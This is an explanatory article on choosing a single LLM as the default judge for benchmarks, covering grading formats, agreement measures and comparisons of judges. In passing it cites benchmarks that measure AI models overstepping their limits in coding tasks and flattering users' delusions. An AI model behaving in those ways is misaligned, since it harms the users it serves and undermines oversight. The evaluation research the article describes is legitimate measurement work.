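# Using one frontier model as the default LLM judge: agreement with human raters and the leniency of other judges

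## What an LLM judge does and why evaluators settle on one model

An LLM judge is a large language model that an evaluator prompts to score, compare or label the outputs of other models. Evaluators use one when no program can check an answer against a key, as with essays, advice, summaries and research reports. Many choose one strong model as the default judge for all their grading. They usually justify this by saying that the model agrees best with human raters, whose scores or votes serve as the standard, and that other judges give nearly everything high marks. Cost and the wish for comparable results often influence the choice too.

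Earlier benchmarks avoided the problem by asking for short answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the coding benchmark HumanEval runs the program that a model writes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that such tests miss much of what people want from a chatbot. For example, the base model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 on MMLU, and Alpaca-13B, a version of it with further training on instructions, scored 48.1. When GPT-4 graded their answers to open-ended questions, they scored 2.6 and 4.5 out of ten. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE do not help much with open-ended questions, because they count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and two good answers may share very few.

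People can grade open-ended answers, but it takes many of them. For MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on the answers of six models. Long outputs take even more work to grade. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that search the web and write cited reports, and needed more than 70 annotators with master's degrees to grade four agents on 50 tasks. With three experts per task, that made 600 gradings, and a fifth agent would need 150 more. Software teams have the same problem with code review. Ullah and Serwadda (2026) write in *Vibe Coding on Trial* that expert reviewers are scarce and expensive, and that their queues add delay.

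### Three ways to grade one answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a ten-year-old why the moon has phases. The chatbot replies that the moon travels around the Earth and that the Earth's shadow gradually covers it, hiding it completely at new moon. The reply is short and friendly, but it is wrong because the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not phases. The phases depend on how much of the moon's sunlit half faces the Earth.

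In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the question, the shadow reply and a second model's reply, and names the better one or declares a tie. If the second reply is a little stiff but gets the sunlit half right, a competent judge should prefer it. In single-answer grading, the judge receives the shadow reply alone and scores it. It might well give the reply 8 out of 10 for clarity and tone if it misses the mistake. In grading with a reference answer, the evaluator adds a correct explanation to the prompt. The shadow reply clearly contradicts that explanation, so its score might drop to 2.

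Zheng and colleagues, who set out these three formats, also described their drawbacks. In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Twenty models make 190 pairs per question, and a careful evaluator runs each pair twice with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first (or, less often, second). Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard reduce the number of comparisons by comparing every model with one fixed baseline. Single-answer grading needs just one call per answer, but it can miss small differences, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the evaluator changes the judge.

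A reference answer helps most when the answer being graded could mislead the judge. In a small test on ten math questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and gave it that solution as a reference in the grading prompt, the failures fell to 3. GPT-4 could often solve the problems but still followed the error in the answer it was grading.

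Current evaluations often mix the formats. Many split single-answer grading into a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks one by one as met or not met. DeepResearch Bench has the judge score the target report and a reference report on the same criteria, and then computes

$$S_{\text{final}} = \frac{S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

where each $S$ on the right is a weighted sum of the criterion scores. A report as good as the reference gets 0.5, and a report with 8 points against the reference's 9 gets about 0.47. The reference here is only a strong example, since a research question of this kind has no single correct report.

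### Chatbot Arena

The best-known human standard for chatbots is Chatbot Arena, a public site that Zheng and colleagues introduced in the same paper. A user puts a question to two anonymous models, reads both answers, votes for one, and then learns which models they were. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. It is now called Arena, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists separate leaderboards for text, vision, code and agents.

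LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, fits a Bradley-Terry model. Each chatbot $i$ has a rating $\theta_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ in a vote is $1/(1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)})$, which depends only on the difference between their ratings. The program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, and the leaderboard lists the chatbots in order of rating.

An evaluator can use Chatbot Arena to check whether a judge picks the same answer as the voter in a single contest, and whether its verdicts overall produce the same ranking of models as the votes do.

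### The case for one default judge

The practice began after Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes about as often as people agreed with each other. Benchmark builders then wrote GPT-4 into their software as the judge. Three years later, *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field and found that most benchmarks still hardcode one particular closed model as the judge. The argument for doing this makes four claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

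Evaluators most often claim that their default judge agrees with human raters better than other models do. A high agreement rate for one model cannot establish this, because the other judges have to grade the same items in the same format and be compared against the same human labels. The claim fails if another judge does equally well, within the error that a small sample allows. It also fails if the ranking changes between tasks, for instance if the best judge of casual chat is a mediocre judge of legal advice. In that case the model might still be a good judge for some purposes, but the claim would no longer justify using it as the default for everything.

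Evaluators also believe that the default judge can tell good answers from bad ones, while other judges score everything highly. This is a claim about models, but the grading format can also inflate scores. Du and colleagues saw uniformly high scores when the judge read reports in isolation, so they added a reference report. The claim would fail if other judges, given the same references and criteria, separated good answers from bad just as well, or if the default judge also scored many bad answers highly. A high average score alone is weak evidence either way, since a judge that adds one point to every answer doesn't change the ranking, at least until scores reach the top of the scale.

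A third argument is that one fixed judge makes results comparable. If every model faces the same judge with the same prompt, no model can owe its lead to an easier grader. This is a reason to keep the judge fixed, and a weak model would serve as well as a strong one. Evidence that the judge changes over time would count against the argument, as would evidence that its errors favor some of the models under test. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that providers update closed models silently and eventually retire them, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o, which several of these benchmarks used. A fixed judge may also prefer answers from its own model family. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, found that changing the judge often reorders the models. An evaluator should therefore not switch judges halfway through a comparison, but a ranking from one judge still partly reflects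 the choice of judge.

Finally, a single judge is supposed to be cheaper than people or a panel. It is hard to dispute that it is cheaper than people. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, put the cost of evaluating one model at $10 to $25 with an LLM judge and listed the cost of human votes only as "Very High." But most of the saving could disappear if an evaluator needed too many human labels to validate and correct the judge.

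The argument that a single judge saves money is much weaker when the alternative is a panel. One judge costs less than three judges of the same price, but prices differ widely. In tests by Lushtaku and colleagues, a thousand verdicts cost $4.16 from the open model Qwen3.5-122B and $0.25 from Gemma 4 31B. A panel of Gemma, GPT-5.4 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 would have cost $1.05 on the same price list, about a quarter of the cost of Qwen alone. The cost argument fails if a cheap panel grades as well as an expensive default judge, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families agreed with human raters more closely than one large judge did.

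The four claims do not all favour the same model. Any judge that stays the same makes results comparable, and cost is a reason to use the smallest model that is good enough. Only agreement with people and the ability to tell good answers from bad are reasons to pay for a frontier model, so the usual justification depends mostly on those two.

### Default judges in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, DeepResearch Bench compared four proprietary models as judges and chose Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview because it agreed most with the human experts overall and cost $0.13 per query, against $0.37 for OpenAI's o3 and $0.47 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only o4-mini, at $0.04, was cheaper. Google's research agent, which also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the reference reports and finished first on the benchmark.

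The default has since changed. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (May 2026) names GPT-5.5 as the benchmark's official judge for report quality, and *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (September 2026) uses GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort. The 2025 comparison could not have included GPT-5.5, so the original reason for choosing the default does not apply to it. The LongCat report also gives results on ResearchRubrics, another benchmark of research agents, which still prescribes Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The report's main table therefore shows scores from two different default judges side by side.

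Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in late 2025, generates test conversations to measure how often a model shows a given behaviour, such as flattering a user's delusions. The default judge for its published results is Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand, tried 11 judge models on them and chose the one whose scores correlated most strongly with their own. They also said that Opus 4.1 agreed with people particularly well at the two ends of the scale, which matters for Bloom because it counts a behaviour as present once the score reaches 7 out of 10. Under this rule, errors in the middle of the scale matter only when they move a transcript across the threshold.

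*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research agents on everyday and work tasks, made a similar comparison. It tested 11 combinations of model and settings on 402 rubric items with human labels and chose the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort and no randomness in its sampling. However, the 402 items came from only 20 responses, and the same model with high reasoning effort was almost as accurate, so the test is better evidence for the choice of model than for the choice of settings.

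*PRBench* (2025), which grades answers to high-stakes professional questions, uses o4-mini as its judge because it agreed with the experts about as well as the larger GPT-4.1 and costs less. *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers language teaching, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed slightly more closely with the human raters, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the better overall balance when stability was also considered.

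*Silent Arbitration* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, chose its primary judge for a different reason. It uses DeepSeek-V3.2 because, in a panel of five judges, that model agreed with the majority of the others on most items. This guards against picking an eccentric judge, but it doesn't show that the judge agrees with people, since a mistake shared by all five models would also raise their agreement with each other.

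## How agreement between a judge and human raters is measured

To test whether a judge agrees with people, an evaluator has it grade a sample of answers that human raters have already graded, then compares the two sets of verdicts. The same judge can score 80% on one measure of agreement and 0 on another, so the claim that a model "agrees best with human raters" means little without the name of the measure.

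### Pass or fail verdicts

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with the same verdict}}{\text{all items}}$$

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that compared judges with experts this way, with agreement rates from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. It is hard to know whether 83% is good, because the figure depends on how often each verdict occurs.

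Suppose human raters accept 80 of 100 answers and a judge accepts all 100. The agreement rate is 80%, although the judge has not caught a single bad answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the humans each accepted answers at random, at their own usual rates. The judge accepts 100% of answers and the humans 80%, so $p_e = 1.0 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. The observed agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1.

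Scott's pi uses the same formula but computes $p_e$ from the pooled verdicts. The judge and the humans together accept 180 times out of 200, or 90%, so $p_e = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and pi is −0.11. Pi is lower than kappa whenever the two sides accept at different rates, so a judge that accepts more answers than people do scores lower on pi than on kappa. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched from kappa to pi in *Judging the Judges* because of documented theoretical problems with kappa.

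Both measures become unstable when one verdict is rare. Suppose human raters find 2 violations in 100 transcripts and the judge also flags 2. If one of its flags matches a human one, agreement is 98% and kappa is 0.49. If neither matches, agreement is still 96%, but kappa falls to −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports several judges with kappas near or below zero on rare violations despite high raw agreement. The same happened between two people in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), where one rater answered yes to all 100 items and the other to 98, which gave 98% agreement and a kappa of 0.

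For this reason *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out and reports two alternatives. PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half, so for two verdicts it equals $2p_o - 1$. Gwet's AC1 sets $p_e = 2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the pooled share of one verdict. Both stay high when one verdict dominates, so a useless judge can score well. The table compares the judge that accepts everything with a second judge that accepts 80 answers, 70 of which the humans also accepted.

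| Measure | Accepts all 100 | Accepts 80, rejects half of the bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.38 |
| Scott's pi | −0.11 | 0.38 |
| PABAK | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

PABAK is the same for both judges, and AC1 is higher for the first, which accepts everything. Reporting a judge's results on good and bad answers separately is safer. The first judge has a sensitivity of 100% (it passes every good answer) and a specificity of 0% (it rejects no bad ones), while the second has 88% and 50%. If the sample contains only two bad answers, specificity is calculated from just those two, and no formula can correct for having so few.

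### Ties

A pairwise comparison can end in a tie, and evaluators treat ties differently when they measure agreement. Suppose human raters pick a winner in 80 of 100 comparisons and call the other 20 ties, while the judge never declares a tie and picks the human winner in 68 of the 80. Agreement is 85% if the ties are excluded and 68% if they are included.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared the verdicts of 21 judges with human verdicts from MT-bench. They excluded human ties from the agreement rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, reached 85% agreement but a kappa of only 0.51. They attributed the gap to chance agreement. However, if the three outcomes were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from tied comparisons, which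 seem to count towards kappa but not towards the agreement rate.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena and removed the human ties but kept the judges' ties. The five judges declared ties in 12% to 22% of comparisons, and each tie counted as a disagreement with the voter. The resulting kappas, from 0.05 to 0.30, are not comparable with those from studies that handle ties differently.

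### Numerical scores

When judge and humans give scores instead of verdicts, exact agreement is too strict, since a 7 and an 8 count as a complete miss. Evaluators often use Spearman's rank correlation instead. It replaces each score with its rank and compares the ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer $i$, and $n$ is the number of answers. (The formula needs a small adjustment when scores are tied.)

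Suppose human raters give five answers the scores 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and a judge gives them 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The order is identical, so $\rho = 1$, but the judge scores every answer two points higher than the humans do. If the evaluator sets a pass mark of 7 out of 10, the humans pass one answer and the judge passes three.

The mean score difference reveals the error:

$$\text{mean difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (J_i - H_i)$$

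with $J_i$ the judge's score and $H_i$ the human one. Here it is +2. On its own it can mislead in the opposite way, because a judge that scores half the answers three points too high and the other half three points too low has a mean difference of 0. Averaging the size of the errors and ignoring their sign avoids this.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, combines order and level in one number. It divides the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers by the total variance:

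$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

In the example, the variance between answers is 5, the variance between the two average levels (5 and 7) is 2, and there is no other error, so the ICC is 5/7, or 0.71. A "consistency" version leaves out $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ and would give this judge a perfect 1, so an ICC is hard to interpret if the evaluator doesn't say which version it is. Both versions also depend on the sample. If all the answers are about equally good, $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ is small and the ICC is low even if the judge's errors are small.

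### From single answers to a ranking of models

Most benchmarks exist to rank models, and a judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank models correctly. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of questions, and a judge reverses the human verdict at random on 30% of them. If $w$ is the true win rate and $e$ the error rate, the judge will on average report a win rate of

$$w_J = 0.5 + (1-2e)(w-0.5)$$

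which comes to 54%. Model A is still ahead, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 4. With 100 questions the judge would put the two models in the right order about four times in five, and with 1,000 questions more than 99% of the time. Random errors average out, at the price of more questions.

Errors that favour one model can reverse a ranking even when the judge usually agrees with people. Suppose model A should win 60% of comparisons against model B, but the judge reverses the verdict in 30% of the cases A should win. The judge then reports a win rate of 42% for A and ranks B first, and adding more questions makes this wrong result look more certain. Yet it agrees with people on 82% of single comparisons, compared with 70% for a judge that makes random errors 30% of the time and still ranks A first. Judges do make errors that favour some models. *Correlated Errors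 in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they made the same mistake.

Han and Kim measured agreement on single votes with kappa and agreement on rankings with Kendall's tau, using the same 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes between nine models. Tau is the number of model pairs that the judge and voters order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Some judges with low agreement on single votes still ranked the models well, while others ranked them badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 but a tau of 0.89, with 2 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a slightly lower kappa of 0.22, but its tau was 0.67, with 6 pairs in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna put 15 pairs in the wrong order.

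Han and Kim also simulated judges that made as many errors as the real judges, but at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range that these simulations produced, so a correlation over only nine models can't distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

Rank correlation also depends on which models are in the test. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which studies search systems, points out that adding systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation even if the judge ranks the best ones poorly. If a judge ranks ten models and reverses the top three but gets the other seven right, Spearman's correlation is 0.95. Among the top three alone, where most evaluators have to choose, it is −1.

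### The Arena-Hard measures

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced three further measures with the benchmark Arena-Hard, because a rank correlation does not account for how certain each position in the ranking is. All three start from bootstrapping, in which the evaluator repeatedly resamples the judge's verdicts at random, with replacement, and recomputes every model's score. The spread of each model's scores gives its confidence interval.

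Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, and if the intervals do not overlap for 152 of them, separability is 80%. High separability does not mean the models are ranked correctly, since a benchmark that simply rewarded the longest answers might also separate models very well.

Agreement with confidence intervals brings in the human ranking. A pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and the human votes both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either leaves them unseparated. The final figure is the average over pairs. MT-bench had a Spearman correlation of 89.9% with the Chatbot Arena ranking but scored only 26.6% on this measure, since its intervals were so wide that most pairs scored 0. (That is slightly more than its separability of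 22.6%, which the definition would not allow if the average covered every pair, so the calculation probably left some pairs out.)

The Brier score measures whether the benchmark is as confident as it should be:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\{i,j\}} \left(\hat{P}_{ij} - O_{ij}\right)^2$$

$\hat{P}_{ij}$ is the share of bootstrap samples in which model $i$ scores below model $j$, $O_{ij}$ is 1 if the human ranking also puts $i$ below $j$ and 0 if not, and $N$ is the number of pairs. A lower score is better. A benchmark that gives an order a probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the human ranking has the same order and 0.81 if it doesn't. With a probability of 0.6, it adds 0.16 or 0.36.

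These measures reflect the whole benchmark, including which questions it uses and how many, so they are useful for comparing judges only if everything else stays the same.

### The human ceiling

Human raters disagree with each other, so a judge can rarely reach 100% agreement with them, and evaluators usually compare its agreement with humans to the agreement among humans. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb, under which a kappa above 0.8 is strong and 0.6 to 0.8 is moderate. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-bench had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, below the moderate range. Human experts had a similar kappa in the MT-bench data that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) used for *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, where two experts agreed on only 66% of items and Fleiss's kappa, a version for several raters, was 0.49. The samples differ, so the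 comparison is rough, but the better judges seem to agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The same kappa would be poor on short trivia questions, because people grading those agree almost perfectly.

Calling human agreement a "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a judge can exceed it. Suppose each rater gives the right verdict on a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two raters then agree on 68% of items. A judge that is always right would agree with a single rater on 80% and with the majority of three raters on 90%. A judge only as good as one rater would agree with that majority on 74%. An evaluator who compares this 74% with the 68% between two people might conclude that the judge is better than a human rater, when the two are equally good. The comparison is fair only if the judge and the human are measured against the same standard.

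Noise in the human ratings also lowers every judge's measured agreement. Each comparison in Han and Kim had only one user's vote, so when all the judges disagreed with the voter, Han and Kim could not tell whether the judges shared a bias or the voter had made an odd choice. Correcting for chance agreement does not solve this problem.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed their test to determine whether a particular LLM can replace human raters on a particular task. It needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

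The evaluator first leaves out one rater and measures how well the LLM's label for each item matches the remaining raters' labels. For categories, this is the share of remaining raters who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is the typical distance from their scores. The evaluator then scores the left-out rater in the same way. Suppose three raters compare two answers and vote A, A and B, and the LLM chooses A. When the rater who voted B is left out, the LLM matches both remaining raters and the left-out rater matches neither, so the LLM wins the item. When a rater who voted A is left out, the LLM and that rater each match one of the two remaining votes, and this draw counts as a win for both.

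Over all items, this gives two proportions for each rater $j$: $\rho_j^f$, the share of items on which the LLM did at least as well as the rater, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which the rater did at least as well as the LLM. A paired t-test then checks whether

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ makes the test easier for the LLM to pass because the LLM costs less than human raters. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The evaluator repeats the test for each rater and applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the share of false positives across related tests. The winning rate $\omega$ is the share of raters against whom the LLM passes, and the LLM may replace human raters if $\omega$ is at least 0.5.

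When the human raters are experts, the margin is generous enough that the LLM can score clearly below them (say, 0.75 against 0.85) and still win, given enough items. A pass means that the LLM is good enough for its price, but not necessarily as good as an expert.

To compare several judges, the evaluator averages $\rho_j^f$ over the raters. This "average advantage probability" is the chance that the LLM does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater. On categorical tasks, it ranked the LLMs almost exactly as plain accuracy did, so the test mainly adds a way to decide whether to use an LLM at all.

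Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four ways of prompting. At least one LLM passed with some prompt on every dataset except MT-bench, the dataset on which the practice of using GPT-4 as a judge is based. GPT-4o did at least as well as a random expert on 77% of MT-bench items, but its winning rate was 0. This may be partly because MT-bench had only about two experts per item, so leaving one out usually left a single person to compare with. On SummEval, a set of graded summaries, no LLM passed until the prompt included four graded examples.

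This test requires all raters to grade the same items, which rules out most crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one at random with the LLM's, and checks how much agreement within the group falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and allows for missing labels and more than two raters. The LLM passes if disagreement grows by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error.

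Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, 35% of the combinations passed with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Results varied most between datasets. Every LLM passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set of persuasion ratings. Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one image dataset because its correct labels were known. Of the 9 combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

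The test is unreliable when human raters hardly agree. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs. Both tests also average over all items, so a judge can pass even if it favours one of the models in a benchmark.

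### When several ratings are reasonable

All these measures assume that each item has one right rating, or at least that a rater's single answer shows what the rater thinks. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which this is false. A sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, so a careful rater might accept both "yes" and "no", which is different from two raters disagreeing. If the form allows only one answer, the rater has to pick, and a judge in the same position may pick differently.

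Suppose 30 of 100 comments are ambiguous in this way, and human raters who must choose answer "no" to all of them. One judge interprets every comment as the humans do but answers "yes" to the ambiguous ones, so it agrees with the humans on 70%. Another judge gets 15 clear comments wrong and misses the ambiguity in the 30 ambiguous ones, but it answers "no" to those, so it agrees on 85% and looks better. If a website's policy is to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, however, the first judge's interpretations lead to the right decision on all 100 comments, and the second judge's on only 55.

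Collecting more forced answers would not solve the problem. If 40% of raters say "yes", those 40% could find only "yes" reasonable and the rest only "no", in which case 40% consider the comment possibly toxic. Or 10% could find only "yes" reasonable while 60% accept both answers and half of those picked "yes", in which case 70% consider it possibly toxic. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers can reveal what raters find reasonable only if the instructions say how to answer when more than one rating fits.

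Guerdan and colleagues then tested eight older commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced answers sometimes selected one that performed up to 30% worse on the final task, such as filtering toxic comments. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, while Mistral Small, which was actually the best judge, ranked second to last. These rankings depend on assumptions about which other ratings people would have accepted, because the datasets contained only their forced answers. The researchers varied those assumptions over a range they had measured in LLMs. The experiment shows that forced answers can lead to a choice of judge that is this much worse, but not how often this happens with real raters.

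The easiest remedy for forced choices is to add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and say exactly when to use it. Otherwise, raters and the judge can mark every rating they find reasonable, and the evaluator can compute the mean squared difference between how often each side includes each option. Evaluators who already have forced-choice ratings can collect this second kind of rating for a subset of items. In the experiments, about 100 items with both kinds were enough to correct most of the error.

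## Agreement with human votes on chatbot answers and rankings

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of the MT-bench raters and with Chatbot Arena users' votes. Researchers have since made the same comparison for newer judges and for whole rankings of models, often finding lower agreement.

### GPT-4 and the votes of 2023

MT-bench has 80 questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to math and coding, and each question has a follow-up. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and the much weaker open models Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Each of the 58 human raters judged answers to at least 20 questions. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues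 recorded a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted. For Chatbot Arena, they randomly sampled 3,000 single-turn votes from the site's first 30,000.

On first-turn answers to MT-bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human rater in 85% of comparisons, while two human raters agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, these figures fall to 66% and 63% on the first turn, and on the second turn GPT-4 agreed with raters in 66% of comparisons and raters agreed with each other in 67%. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the results support the claim that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but not that it did better.

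Excluding ties removed 484 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and human raters. At least one side had called a tie in each of those 484, and the published percentages imply that both had done so in only about a third of them. Pairs of human raters agreed on ties no more often. GPT-4 and the raters therefore usually agreed on the winner when both picked one, but often disagreed about whether the answers were tied.

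The Chatbot Arena votes allow a comparison between judges, because GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 graded them too.

| Judge | Agreement without ties | Votes left without ties | Agreement with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 1,944 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 1,567 | 54% |
| Claude-v1 | 84% | 1,475 | 53% |

When they gave a clear verdict, the three judges matched the user's almost equally often. GPT-4's lead came mostly from giving clear verdicts more often. It picked the user's winner in about 1,690 of some 3,060 votes, compared with roughly 1,300 for GPT-3.5 and 1,240 for Claude-v1. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 more often changed their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, which counted as a tie. Their agreement rates of 83% and 84% probably slightly overstate how well they match users, because each rate covers only the votes on which that judge gave a clear verdict, and those were likely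 easier to judge. A judge that declares many ties may still rank models correctly, but it may need more questions to separate them.

Agreement also depended heavily on which models were being compared. When Zheng and colleagues calculated it separately for each pair of models on MT-bench, it rose from 70% for evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. If half of a benchmark's pairs had 70% agreement and the other half 98%, overall agreement would be 84%, close to the widely cited figure. The six models of 2023 varied widely in quality, with GPT-4 giving its own answers 9.0 out of ten and LLaMA-13B's 2.6. For two strong models of similar quality, agreement is likely to be nearer to 70%.

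Single-answer grading, in which GPT-4 scored each answer separately, agreed with human raters almost as well as pairwise comparison did. When Zheng and colleagues converted the scores into verdicts, the verdicts matched the raters in 85% of first-turn comparisons excluding ties and 60% including them. Single-answer grading produced more ties than pairwise comparison.

MT-bench raters who disagreed with GPT-4 also read its explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. It may, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong verdict.

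### Arena-Hard and its four judges

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard-Auto, usually called Arena-Hard, to reproduce the Chatbot Arena ranking of models without collecting new votes. They started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. They removed prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged below five. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while flirty texting strategies scored low. The final benchmark has two prompts from each of 250 topics.

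To grade a model, the judge compares its 500 answers with those of a fixed baseline model, originally GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge writes its own solution first and then rates its preference on a five-point scale, so a large loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. It judges every pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 verdicts and costs about $20. A Bradley-Terry model converts the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline, and the win rates determine the ranking.

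Li and colleagues used four judges to rank 20 models and compared each judge's ranking with the Chatbot Arena ranking of April 2024. A lower Brier score is better.

| Judge | Agreement with confidence intervals | Spearman correlation | Separability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 90.9% | 93.2% | 87.4% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 95.2% | 82.1% | 0.064 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 77.0% | 83.7% | 0.170 |
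| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 70.5% | 81.6% | 0.196 |

GPT-4-Turbo was the default judge, and by the first measure it deserved to be. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had the higher Spearman correlation and the better Brier score, so "the judge that agrees best with people" could have meant either model. An evaluator who cared most about separating similar models would have chosen GPT-4-Turbo, and one who cared about the overall order would have chosen Gemini. (Using both together did slightly better than GPT-4-Turbo on all four measures.)

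The gap between these two judges and the other two, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, is much larger, and it remains whichever measure is used. Claude 3 Opus was among the strongest chatbots of its day but a poor judge here, and it was also more lenient. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B separated about as many pairs of models as Gemini did, so their low agreement must come largely from pairs that they separated with confidence but put in the wrong order.

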